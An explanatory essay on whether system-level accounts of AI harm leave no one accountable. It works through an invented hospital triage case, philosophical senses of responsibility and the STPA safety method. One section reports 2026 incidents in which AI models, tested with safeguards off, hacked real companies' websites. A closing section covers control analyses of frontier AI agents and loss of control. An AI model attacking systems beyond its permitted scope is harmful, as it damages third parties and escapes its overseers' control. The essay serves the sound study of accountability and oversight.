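# Whether system-level accounts of AI risk leave no one accountable and delay action

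## What a system-level account of AI harm is, and what it means to be responsible

A system-level account of AI risk attributes harm to the interaction of people, organisations, rules and technology, rather than to a single component or actor. When an AI product hurts someone, this account includes the company that trained the model, the firm that sells the product, the staff who use it, the regulator that allowed it and the commercial pressures on all of them. Critics say that such a broad explanation spreads responsibility until no one is accountable for the failure, and that it gives no one an obvious thing to fix. Long before AI, engineers, lawyers and philosophers argued about who should answer for accidents in large organisations, and both sides of the AI debate borrow from their arguments.

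The usual alternative to a system-level account is to sort AI risks by where the harm starts. The categories include misuse (a person uses a system to cause harm), misalignment (the system pursues aims that its developers did not intend) and accident (something malfunctions or someone makes a mistake, and nobody wanted the result). An inquiry would naturally look first at the user in a case of misuse, the developer's training methods in a case of misalignment, and the faulty part in an accident. Advocates of system-level framings argue that harm often comes from the way the parts fit together, and that an inquiry that stops at the apparent starting point will miss that cause.

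A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that build, run and oversee it. Chen and Metcalf (2024), in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, trace the term "sociotechnical" to the Tavistock Institute, a group of British social researchers who advised a coal mine owner after the Second World War. The owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns offset the gains. The researchers found that the machines had broken up small, stable teams that had worked their own tunnels and been paid by weight, a problem that an engineer looking only at the machinery would have missed.

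Chen and Metcalf's medical example is SepsisWatch, a machine-learning program that helps clinicians at Duke University Hospital spot sepsis, a deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. Its designers modelled physicians' diagnostic skill, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of running the program and interpreting its output. Researchers credited its success partly to how these staff rebuilt their routines around it.

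An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University uses the same idea to criticize current AI regulation. It faults regulators and companies for managing risk component by component, with each firm attending to its own artefact. Its example is Hurricane Katrina, where the focus on the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, although run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. The example is persuasive about causes, but it also shows why critics worry about accountability, since a levee has a builder and an owner but nobody in particular owns "hollowed out public services".

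### An invented case

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a triage tool, software that rates how urgently each arriving patient needs a doctor. A vendor built the tool on an AI company's general-purpose model. The AI company updates the model, and the tool starts giving some seriously ill patients lower scores than before. The hospital's IT team has set the alert threshold (the score at which the tool warns staff) too high, so no warning appears. Management has stopped having a second clinician review low-priority ratings. A hurried nurse accepts a wrong low-priority rating, the patient waits for hours, and the delay causes lasting harm.

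The AI company, the vendor, the IT team, the management and the nurse all contributed. The case does not specify what the vendor knew about the update or whether anyone warned the hospital.

Someone who sorts harms by source would classify this as an accident and trace it to the update, which makes the AI company the first candidate for blame. A system-level account would name all five parties and the links between them. Whether the system-level account leaves no one accountable depends on what "responsible" means.

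### Six senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsible" with the story of a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it. The courts held him responsible for a crime in one case and for the losses in another, and he remains morally responsible for the deaths. He always said that the winter storms were responsible. He was wrong about the facts, but his claim makes sense because a storm can be responsible for a wreck in the sense of causing it, even though it can't be held legally liable.

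*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI and sets out conditions for each sense of responsibility. The widest sense is causal contribution, which covers any party that was a cause of the harm, even if it was not the main one. A party qualifies if its conduct was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the harm (the NESS test). In the triage case, the lowered ratings, the high threshold, the missing review and the nurse's acceptance together suffice for the patient to go unseen. If any one is removed, the set no longer suffices. With the review in place, for instance, a second clinician catches the error. The AI company changed the model and the vendor built a tool that depends on it, so both contributed to the lowered ratings, and all five parties pass the test.

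That result settles very little about responsibility. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for moral responsibility and, generally, for liability, but not sufficient for either. Guidance from NHS England, which they cite, advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether because of its association with blame.

A party can also have role responsibility, which is a task it holds before anything has happened, such as the captain's duty to care for his passengers. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, summarised in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), frames this as the question of whose duty it was, or is, to do something about a problem. In the hospital, the IT team was responsible for the threshold, management for staffing and procedure, the nurse for the patient at the desk, and the vendor for keeping its tool working.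 The AI company, whose customer is the vendor, may have had no task that concerned this hospital.

Somebody should also have checked whether the threshold still made sense after the update. If the hospital assumed the vendor would do it, and the vendor assumed the hospital would, nobody was responsible for the check. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, lists unassigned duties as one type of failure, alongside duties that two parties duplicate and duties that nobody communicates. Porter and colleagues add that a reasonable role should be clear, fit the context, be achievable in practice and not conflict with the holder's other duties. A nurse with no time and no second reader may formally have a duty that nobody could carry out on a busy night.

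Culpability, or deserving blame, requires more than a role and a causal link. Under Porter and colleagues' conditions, a party is culpable only if it was a cause of the harm, could in practice have chosen otherwise, was in a position to foresee the result, and fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. Management fits these conditions best. It chose to drop the review, and it could foresee what might follow because reviews exist to catch such errors. The IT team's culpability depends on whether it had any evidence that the threshold was wrong. The vendor has little excuse if it heard about the update and shipped it untested, but a better one if it heard nothing. The AI company may not have known that anybody was using its model to rate patients. The nurse had minutes to decide and no colleague to check with, so the nurse's control and knowledge were limited.

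Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and a party can be liable without deserving blame. In common-law countries, Porter and colleagues explain, a patient who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused harm of the kind the duty covers. But an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong without being at fault itself (vicarious liability), and under strict product liability a producer may have to pay for a defective product even if it took care. The patient could therefore sue the hospital, which employs three of the five parties but is a separate legal person from all of them. The patient could perhaps also sue the vendor, if the court treats the tool as a defective product. The IT team, whose threshold suppressed the warning, might never appear in the case.

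Accountability has a narrower meaning in the study of government than in conversation. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences may be informal, and someone other than the forum may impose them. On Bovens's view, if no consequences are possible, the actor is only providing information. If the AI company publishes a frank account of the update on its website, but no particular body can question the company or impose consequences on it, the company is transparent but not accountable.

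Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame, which can be confusing because a party can deserve blame without having to answer to a forum, and vice versa. In the triage case, the nurse answers to a superior and a licensing body, and management answers to the hospital's board and probably to a health regulator. The vendor answers to the hospital to the extent their contract requires. The AI company, whose contract is with the vendor, may answer to nobody about this patient.

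Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring about a better state of affairs, whoever caused the present one. The philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the idea to address sweatshop labour. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) reports that a single American clothing retailer had contracts with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and that nobody could trace a given worker's hardship to a given purchase. Young proposed that everyone who contributes to such a process shares a duty to help change it, whether or not they are to blame. This duty adds to ordinary liability, so a factory manager who breaks labour law still deserves punishment. Young had continuing injustice in mind, not a single patient's injury. But the high threshold and the missing review are continuing conditions, so on her reasoning all five parties should help correct them before the next patient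 arrives.

Mattias Gunnemyr (2020) disputes the link to participation in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*. He argues that taking part in a harmful structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a forward-looking duty. If he is right, a body that had no part in the case, such as a medical association, might have the duty, and one of the five might not. The disagreement matters most for structural risk, which arises from incentives and conditions such as competition, without any one actor's error or malice.

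How the event is described also matters. In an earlier version of their paper, Porter and colleagues observe that a very general description, such as the safety of an AI-enabled system, makes it harder to identify who is responsible. They add that a person may be responsible for acting on a diagnosis but not for the decision threshold behind it. For example, "The system failed the patient" names no one, while "The IT team set the threshold so high that no warning appeared" names a team and a decision. A system-level account could contain either sentence, so the critics' objection applies more clearly to vague accounts than to system-level framing as such.

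### Two claims inside one charge

Critics make two claims against system-level accounts of AI harm. The first is that these accounts leave no one accountable. This is a version of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to. The second is that they leave nothing tractable to do, because an official given a list of twenty contributing conditions would not know where to start. The two claims are easy to confuse because naming a culprit can seem like fixing the problem.

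Action and accountability can each occur without the other. Suppose the hospital restores the review and lowers the threshold the next morning, but no board, court or regulator ever asks anyone to explain. The hospital has acted, but nobody has been held accountable. Or suppose the licensing body suspends the nurse after a full hearing, but the hospital changes nothing. Someone has answered for the harm, in Bovens's sense, but the hospital will still apply the same threshold to the next patient, with no second reader.

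In reply to the first claim, Chen and Metcalf write that a sociotechnical perspective "expands the scope of responsibility", because developers can no longer disown a product once it is in use. They deny that the term is a catch-all for whatever is "too hard to do", but concede that some technologists have arguably used it to dismiss social complexities that those technologists consider outside an engineer's job. So the framing can serve as an excuse, though it need not. Their argument that developers, deployers and regulators all have duties enlarges role responsibility, but it does not supply a forum that can question them. Where no such forum exists, the critics' first claim still stands.

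The Knight essay bears on the second claim. It names several places to intervene, including data sets, models, organisational processes and professional training, and it recommends that policymakers start by mapping the technical and organisational components related to one particular harm. This is a good answer to the complaint that there is nothing to do, but a weaker one to the complaint that there is too much, since someone still has to choose where to intervene.

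The two claims also need different evidence. Testing the first means finding out whether anyone had to explain their conduct to a body with some power over them. Testing the second means finding out whether anyone changed a condition that had produced the harm, and how long they took.

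## The charge that responsibility is spread until no one holds it

The difficulty behind this charge is older than AI. Many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, so it is hard to call any one of them morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and Mark Bovens developed the analysis in a 1998 book and later articles. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson points out that when many people contribute to a harm, those who bear some responsibility are less likely to recognize it, and others are less likely to hold them accountable.

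Critics can make a serious argument that system-level accounts leave no one responsible for harm. Culpability requires knowledge, control and wrongdoing, and if a harm came from the interaction of many contributions, perhaps no individual meets all three conditions. Then nobody deserves blame or has to take responsibility. Everyone who works in such a system can also foresee this, and may take a little less care. Defenders can't answer the argument by showing that the system-level account is true, because on this argument its truth would be enough to excuse everyone.

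### Four barriers, and their machine-learning versions

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability and named four barriers to it: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revised all four for machine learning.

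Ordinary software already had the problem of many hands, since separate teams write separate modules and rely on other firms' code and hardware. Machine learning involves still more people. One group frames the problem and chooses the data, another trains and compares models, and another monitors the chosen model in use. They often start from a general-purpose model that many people at a different company built. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through all this as a technical challenge that people can address, not a limit on what anyone can know.

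The "bugs" barrier is the habit of treating software errors as natural hazards that nobody has to answer for. The excuse is more plausible in machine learning, because even a good statistical model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that is 94% accurate in testing. If it misses a tumour, the developers can say they expected some misses. If its accuracy later falls well below 94%, they can call that a bug and avoid admitting negligence.

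People can also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The bullet was a cause, but it had no intent. A developer today can blame the detector's error rate, or randomness in its training, as though no one had decided what error rate was acceptable.

Ownership without liability means that companies claim strong property rights in their software but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what it does. Cooper and colleagues add that AI vendors now cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and that some manufacturers shift the blame to the user.

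Only the many-hands barrier depends on the number of contributors. A programmer working alone could still call an error a bug, blame the machine and disclaim liability. When an AI company's statement makes these excuses, they are therefore evidence of evasion, but they don't by themselves show a fault in system-level explanation. Cooper and colleagues also propose strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, a remedy that works even when blame is hard to assign.

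### How knowledge, control and wrongdoing can all fail

In the triage case as first told, management looked the most culpable. A few changes make even management hard to blame.

Nobody has all the facts that together would amount to a clear warning. The AI company knows that it has updated its model, but not that a hospital relies on it. The vendor has seen a notice describing the update as minor. The IT team knows the alert threshold but not that the scores have fallen, and management believes that the alert makes a second reader unnecessary. The nurse knows the score and sees a full waiting room.

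Control fails in a similar way, because each party can change only its own part. The AI company can't restore the review and the nurse can't lower the threshold, so nobody controls the whole outcome.

There may also be no wrongdoing. Suppose the vendor ran every test in its contract, the IT team used the vendor's recommended threshold, management copied a staffing plan that had worked elsewhere, and the nurse followed the protocol. Each could have been more careful, but a reasonable supervisor might have accepted each decision.

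Reinhart, in *The many-hands and many-causes problems*, separates two difficulties that this version of the case combines: many people acted together, and the harm came from a combination of factors that nobody anticipated. The first mainly threatens the control condition, while the second mainly threatens the knowledge condition. A small team could face the second difficulty without the first.

### Three lapses out of five

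The control condition gives critics their neatest example. In the original case, restoring any one safeguard would have saved the patient. Suppose instead that the hospital has five safeguards: the AI company tests its updates on medical ratings, the vendor retests its tool, the IT team keeps the threshold right, management keeps the review, and the nurse looks at the patient as well as the score. Harm follows whenever at least three of these lapse, and on the night in question all five do.

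Any three of the five lapses were enough to harm the patient. If the nurse had checked the patient, the other four lapses would still have caused the harm, and the same is true of each of the other parties. Even if two of them had done their jobs, the patient would still have come to harm. Each party can therefore truthfully tell an inquiry that its own compliance would have changed nothing. If the inquiry excuses one party on that ground, it has to excuse all five.

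The excuse shouldn't work for any of them, because it assumes that conduct causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Under the NESS test, conduct is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Any three of the five lapses are enough for harm, which makes ten sufficient sets of three, and each party belongs to six of them. So all five contributed, although none was decisive alone. Similarly, if five people push a parked car into a river when three could have moved it, we wouldn't excuse any of them on the grounds that the other four would have managed.

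The excuse also depends on hindsight. When deciding whether to look up from the score, the nurse doesn't know that every other safeguard has lapsed. Suppose each of the other four lapses independently for one patient in ten. If the nurse checks, harm requires at least three of those four to lapse, and the probability is 4(0.1³)(0.9) + 0.1⁴, or 0.37%. If the nurse doesn't check, two lapses among the four are enough, and the probability rises to 5.23%. Skipping the check makes harm about fourteen times as likely. The same arithmetic applies to the other parties, so each had a good reason beforehand to comply, even though its compliance alone would not have prevented the harm.

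The independence assumption is generous, because in a real hospital one budget cut might disable several safeguards on the same night, which would change the figures. A party that knew the other four had lapsed would also be right that its own check could not help this patient, though it would have a strong reason to raise the alarm. And the calculation doesn't show that all five are culpable, since a party may have a separate excuse, such as lack of time. An inquiry can examine each party's excuse separately.

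### Thompson's defence of personal responsibility

Thompson described the problem of many hands to resist the conclusion that nobody is responsible. He argued in 1980 that the two usual responses "distort" the idea of responsibility. The hierarchical response assigns responsibility to whoever is in charge, and the collective response assigns it to the whole body. In his 2014 paper, he objects that a leader who announces that he or she "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for other responsible people often stops there. He also objects that if only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson accepts sanctions against organisations, but not as a substitute for finding the individuals responsible.

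He proposes instead that people are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions were a cause of it, and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Whether an inquiry finds anyone responsible then depends largely on how it applies these criteria. If it asks who caused the environmental damage from a massive oil spill, it may find nobody. It is more likely to find someone if it asks who failed to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well.

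Thompson also argues that an executive can be responsible without having foreseen what a particular subordinate would do, because some kinds of failure are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. This weakens management's excuse in the revised triage case. Management could not have predicted this update, but hospital managers know that software changes and that hurried staff trust the number on the screen.

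Thompson concedes part of the charge. Even after an inquiry has assigned all the blame it fairly can, he writes, the size of a disaster may exceed the sum of what individuals did. His remedy is to appoint identifiable people to oversee the organisation's design, who can be blamed next time if they neglect the job. He admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more hands. The plan is sensible for future cases, but it doesn't find anyone to answer for the whole of the harm already done.

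### Evidence from AI development

For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and academia. Under guidelines for responsible AI, engineers are supposed to consider how their systems might cause harm, but the participants often did not see this as within their power, ability or responsibility. They left some of the work to low-status staff. They thought some of it belonged to the next or the previous person in the chain, and if everyone in the chain thinks this, nobody does it.

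For *Many hands make many fingers to point* (2023), Slota, Fleischmann, Greenberg and colleagues interviewed 26 people from AI research, law and policy, with funding from the technology company Cisco. The participants said that accountable systems are hard to build because people design, deploy and regulate AI in separate places. This leaves users who don't understand a system in depth with little power to contest what it does to them. Slota and colleagues conclude that accountability depends on building systems that people can question, challenge and adjust in use.

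These interviews are good evidence of what people in the field believe but weaker evidence about responsibility itself, because an engineer who thinks that harm is somebody else's job may be mistaken, and neither study counted how many actual harms went unanswered. Widder and Nafus's findings also don't fit the charge well. Their engineers were thinking at the level of components: they set the questions aside because they worked on modules and saw the rest as other people's business. Widder and Nafus recommend that engineers pay more attention to their relations and obligations inside and outside the supply chain, which means taking a wider view of the system.

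Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in the conceptual paper *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that holding companies responsible instead of individual engineers often fails too, because many AI products now come from a chain of companies. Typically, a customer's application sends data to an AI provider, whose model processes it on machines the provider controls and returns the result. The provider controls the model, but the customer decides what to use it for, and the provider usually does little to check who the customer is or what it intends. A single large cloud company may supply several links in the same chain, and the links keep changing. Each company can see only part of the chain, and Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of its view the "accountability horizon". In the triage case, the AI company may see no further than the vendor.

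Cobbe and colleagues conclude that it has become much harder to find the right organisation to hold accountable, not that no single organisation should ever be. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, takes their argument to mean that it may be impossible to tell which company, or which combination of companies, caused a given output. But the reviewer also considers existing legal tools useful, including joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several liable parties. A patient might therefore have someone to sue even if no expert could work out which companies caused the harm.

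### Meta, Anthropic and Irregular

In the summer of 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models before release, had set up the environments for some of these tests. Pardesi, Sultan and Dey reported for Reuters in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* that on 5 August Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving a Meta model internet access, and said it was investigating. Irregular replied that this was the same problem with its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

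Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a longer account. Its engineers had invented a company name for a test in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data. The name matched a real website's domain, their background check missed this, and the test environment had internet access. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site. Irregular adds that such tests usually have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, and that the site lacked several common security practices. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports another contributing factor. According to OpenAI and Anthropic, AI companies switch off their models' safeguards for these tests to measure raw capability.

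This is a problem of many hands, but Meta's statement names one firm and one error, so it is not a system-level account. The statement may well be accurate, but it leaves Meta's own part unexplained, including whether anyone at Meta had inspected the test environment and who was supposed to be watching the model. An inquiry that accepted the statement as complete would blame the named firm and have no reason to ask about Meta's part.

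Anthropic, by contrast, said that "many factors contributed" to its own incidents, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. It also said that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", Mexico Business News reported in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. So a company can describe many causes and still accept the whole job of repair. By saying "as if", however, Anthropic stopped short of accepting the blame.

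### A proposal to share responsibility with the machines

In *Beyond the Responsibility Gap*, a recent paper in the journal *Topoi*, the philosopher Hyungrae Noh defends a position much closer to the view critics attack. The gap arises when an AI system causes harm that nobody intended and that is hard to attribute to anyone. According to BetaNews's *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm*, Noh argues that AI systems lack the intentions and understanding that traditional ethics expects of a responsible agent, while the people involved often can't predict what the systems will do. He concludes that programmers, developers, users and AI systems share a duty to deal with the harm, even if nobody foresaw it. According to the university's press release, in EEJournal's *Pusan National University Study Reveals a Shared Responsibility*, only AI systems with enough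 autonomy share this duty.

A critic could say that this spreads responsibility almost as far as possible. The fairest reply is that Noh's main aim is to get people to correct errors promptly and stop them from happening again, not to distribute blame. This is forward-looking responsibility, which doesn't depend on anyone's guilt.

The machines' share of responsibility is harder to defend. Noh himself accepts that AI systems can't explain why they act as they do. An actor that can't explain itself can't be accountable in Bovens's sense, and it is unclear what consequence a forum could impose on it. If a hospital assigned the triage model the duty to notice its own bad ratings, and the model failed, some person would still have to find and repair the failure. Until somebody gives that person the job, the shared duty is incomplete. Assigning responsibility to the machine is also a more generous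 form of Nissenbaum's scapegoat barrier, because people may no longer feel responsible for what they assign to it.

### Dispersed by the work or by the wording

The charge could refer to two ways of losing responsibility. People may divide the work so that no one has all three of the knowledge, power and duty to prevent a harm. Or some people may have had all three, but a later description of the harm leaves them out.

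Thompson criticises how the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 described what went wrong. The commission chose not to assign individual blame. It wrote of a "failure of imagination", and it discussed management in impersonal phrases such as "information was not shared". Thompson objects that a reader who wanted to prevent a repetition could not tell whose job to redesign. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill also found systemic failures, serious enough to cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry. But it still traced the blowout to "a series of identifiable mistakes" by three named companies, and many of the mistakes it listed pointed to specific people or small groups.

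Irregular's statements show the same contrast within one firm. When Anthropic's incidents became public, PBS News reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that Irregular had called for "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem", which gives no one in particular anything to do. Irregular later said that its own engineering team had picked the name and missed the match, which identifies a team and a decision.

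Rewording an account can't fix a faulty division of work. If the vendor and the hospital each left the threshold check to the other, an accurate account has to include the fact that nobody was responsible for it. An inquiry confined to the model update would miss this. The system-level account reveals the gap but did not cause it, so the charge counts against system-level accounts only when their wording spreads out responsibility that someone actually held.

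Even careful system-level accounts give critics some reason to worry. Citing studies of climate debates, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (2025) that stories about systems and stories about individuals crowd each other out because public attention is limited. They object that blaming users protects companies, which is the reverse of the critics' complaint, but stories about systems could also draw attention away from responsible individuals. A headline may not have room for both kinds of finding, even if a long inquiry report does. Vague descriptions can also affect how people later divide the work, because managers who expect the next inquiry to blame "culture" have less reason to write down who checks the threshold.

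## The reply from system safety: every controller has named duties

Safety engineers answer the charge with a method for working out who has to do what. They treat a system as a set of controllers. A controller is any person, team, organisation or machine that issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The engineers then write down what each controller must do to keep the process safe. A system-level account can therefore end with a list of posts and the duties of each, rather than with "the system failed".

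The method comes from Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) describes its accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Analysts apply the model using STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for dangers before an accident and CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to examine an accident afterward.

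### An accident in which nothing broke

In 2012 a Tupolev aircraft landing in Moscow ran into a highway embankment. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) use the accident to show what older methods miss. Thrust reversers slow a plane after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so the aircraft blocks them until switches register weight on the wheels. This plane touched down softly and a little late, in a crosswind, and the switches did not register its weight. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and raised engine power to stop faster. Without the reversers, the extra power pushed the plane forwards.

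Leveson and Thomas ask which component failed and answer that none did. Traditional hazard analysis divides a system into parts, estimates how often each part fails and combines the figures, which they accept works when the parts act independently. But they argue that safety is an emergent property, one that arises from how the parts interact and can't be determined by examining each part alone. In *Safety-III*, a paper about healthcare, Leveson (2026) gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall but is safe to fire only in the desert.

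STAMP therefore treats safety as a control problem. A safety constraint is a condition that must hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Controllers enforce the constraint through their commands and learn from feedback whether it still holds. Each controller acts on a process model, its belief about the state of the process. The Moscow pilots' process model was wrong about the reversers, so a command that normally helps stop the plane made it accelerate.

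Leveson and Thomas interpret control broadly, to include regulation, insurance, the courts and an organisation's culture as well as interlocks and operating procedures. A nurse and a health regulator can therefore appear in the same diagram, each with constraints to enforce. This makes the method attractive to people who want to use a system-level account to identify who is responsible.

Leveson and Thomas also claim that in all the comparisons made so far, STPA found every accident scenario that the older methods found, and many more. They developed the method, and some of the comparisons they cite come from MIT's own workshops on it, so the claim comes from advocates of the method. The argument about duties doesn't depend on this claim, because a method could be mediocre at predicting accidents and still be good at showing who was supposed to prevent them.

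### STPA applied to the triage tool

STPA has four steps. The analyst defines the losses to prevent, draws the control structure (the hierarchy of controllers, with commands running down it and feedback running up), identifies how each command could become unsafe, and works out why that might happen.

In the hospital case, the loss is lasting harm to a patient from delayed treatment. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to that loss, in this case a seriously ill patient waiting longer than the clinical limit for the condition. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to mention individual components when they state a hazard, so "the update lowered the scores" is a possible cause rather than a hazard. Starting with the waiting time lets an analyst consider all five parties, whereas starting with the update would single out the AI company.

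Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that no seriously ill patient may wait beyond the limit. A further constraint is that if a patient does wait too long, someone must notice and bring the treatment forward before the delay does lasting harm.

The control structure starts with the queue of patients. The nurse controls the queue by giving each patient a priority, and gets feedback by looking at the patients. The tool sends the nurse a score and sometimes a warning. The IT team controls the tool through the alert threshold and an on-off switch, and can see whether the software is running. Management controls the nurse and the IT team through procedures and staffing, and receives waiting-time figures and incident reports. The vendor supplies the tool and its instructions, and gets feedback through support requests. The AI company supplies the vendor with the model and update notices, and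 gets feedback only from the vendor.

Next the analyst takes one command at a time. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller doesn't give it when safety requires it;
- the controller gives it when it creates a hazard;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the controller stops it too soon or keeps it in force too long.

Suppose management has the authority to suspend the tool, after which nurses rate every patient by hand. Management may never do so, and patients with wrong low ratings go on waiting. Or it may suspend a tool that is working well, on a night when there are too few nurses to rate everyone by hand, and the sickest patients wait longer. It may act too late, hours after the first wrong ratings, or too early, before a second clinician is back on duty to help. It may lift the suspension too soon, when the vendor announces a repair but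 the IT team hasn't corrected the threshold. Or it may leave the tool off for weeks after everything is fixed, while tired nurses make mistakes that the tool would have caught.

An investigator who asked only whether management had suspended the tool would miss most of these failures. The list is also fairer to management than the rule "when in doubt, switch it off", which would be bad advice on a night with too few nurses.

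The last step is to explain why an unsafe command might occur, or why a safe one might have no effect. Perhaps management didn't suspend the tool because no report of wrong ratings had reached it. Or perhaps management emailed the order in the evening and the night shift never read it. The tool stays on in both cases, but the first failure is in the feedback to management and the second is in the route from management to the ward.

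The table gives one constraint and one duty for each party, all connected with suspending the tool.

| Controller | Constraint | Duty | Feedback for that duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | A score must not decide the priority of a patient who looks much sicker than it suggests | Rate that patient by hand and report the mismatch | Sees both the patient and the score, but only for a few minutes |
| IT team | The tool must stop when management orders it and stay off until management lifts the order | Operate the switch and confirm that the tool is off | Sees whether the tool is running |
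| Management | The tool must not stay in use while it underrates seriously ill patients, or go off before nurses can cope without it | Decide when to suspend the tool and when to restore it | None that shows whether the ratings are right |
| Vendor | The tool must not stay in service on a model that the vendor hasn't tested | Retest after each update and tell hospitals to suspend the tool if ratings shift | Receives update notices, but no patient outcomes |
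| AI company | An update must not replace the old model before vendors have tested the new one | Warn vendors and keep the old model available in the meantime | None from hospitals |

The tool is also a controller in Leveson's sense, because it sends warnings to the nurse, but a person has to answer for its settings. If the analyst repeats the exercise for the command "set the threshold", they may find that nobody has the job of checking the threshold after an update. The analyst would then have to leave the name blank and treat the missing name as a finding.

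### Duties without feedback

Management has the duty to suspend the tool but no way to tell when it should. The second review used to catch individual errors, and management could also have used it to track how often clinicians disagreed with the ratings. When management ended the review, it removed both a safeguard and its own best source of information. This weakens any later plea of ignorance, because even if management sincerely believed the tool was working, it had stopped collecting the evidence that would have shown otherwise.

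The nurse is in the opposite position, able to see that a patient looks sicker than the score suggests but unable to suspend the tool for the whole department. To connect the evidence with the authority to act on it, the hospital could give nurses that power or make sure that their doubts reach a manager within minutes.

Leveson's criticism of American healthcare fits this case. She argues that most efforts to improve safety have focused on individuals such as doctors and nurses, who have only limited control over how a hospital runs. She also writes that healthcare, like aviation, gets feedback from reporting systems and audits, but that this feedback tends to be less complete and less rigorous than in aviation. These are judgements about a whole sector, and a particular hospital might do much better.

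The AI company lacks feedback because it deals only with the vendor. The hospital's management could restore the review right away, but it can't order the AI company to collect reports from emergency departments. That would take a chain of contracts or a legal requirement.

A duty can also fail because two controllers hold it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *System Safety Introduction*, a set of teaching slides, gives the example of the mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany, where the automatic collision-avoidance system gave the two planes coordinated instructions while air traffic control gave independent ones. The slides also contrast the communication links that were "theoretically in place" with those that actually existed. In the hospital, the vendor might switch the tool back on remotely while management believed it was off. An analyst who relied on the official organisation chart could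 easily miss that.

### What three studies found in frontier AI

Several researchers have recently tried these methods on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined how an AI company that uses a language-model agent for internal research might lose confidential material. His control structure includes developers, human auditors, the team that maintains the safeguards and software components.

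One command he analysed is that team's decision to shut down the agent. The team might fail to shut it down when material was leaking, shut it down when nothing had leaked, act too late, or keep it off after the investigation had finished and the team had dealt with the problem. These failures follow the same pattern as those for suspending the triage tool, and they again include a needless shutdown. Mylius notes that AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying hazards, but describe no systematic method. He proposes using STPA alongside the companies' existing tests and procedures. He demonstrated it on a published scenario, so his analysis doesn't show how any real company divides these duties.

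Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, considered a simpler arrangement, in which human controllers oversee a process that contains an AI system. They listed the ways control might fail, two of which directly concern responsibility. Safety constraints may be missing because of collective action problems in which "no single actor feels responsible for establishing constraints". Controllers may also know that they should restrict the AI system but not do so, because their organisation has come to depend on it for revenue or essential services.

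The missing constraints are very close to what critics of system-level accounts have in mind, and Barrett and colleagues don't resolve the problem. They note that the management and regulatory layers above the human controllers affect which constraints exist, but otherwise leave those layers outside the scope of their study. They also leave systems without any single controller to future work. The unwilling controllers are easier to deal with because they had the knowledge and power to act and didn't use them. Investigators who knew what those controllers' duty was would have little trouble deciding whom to question.

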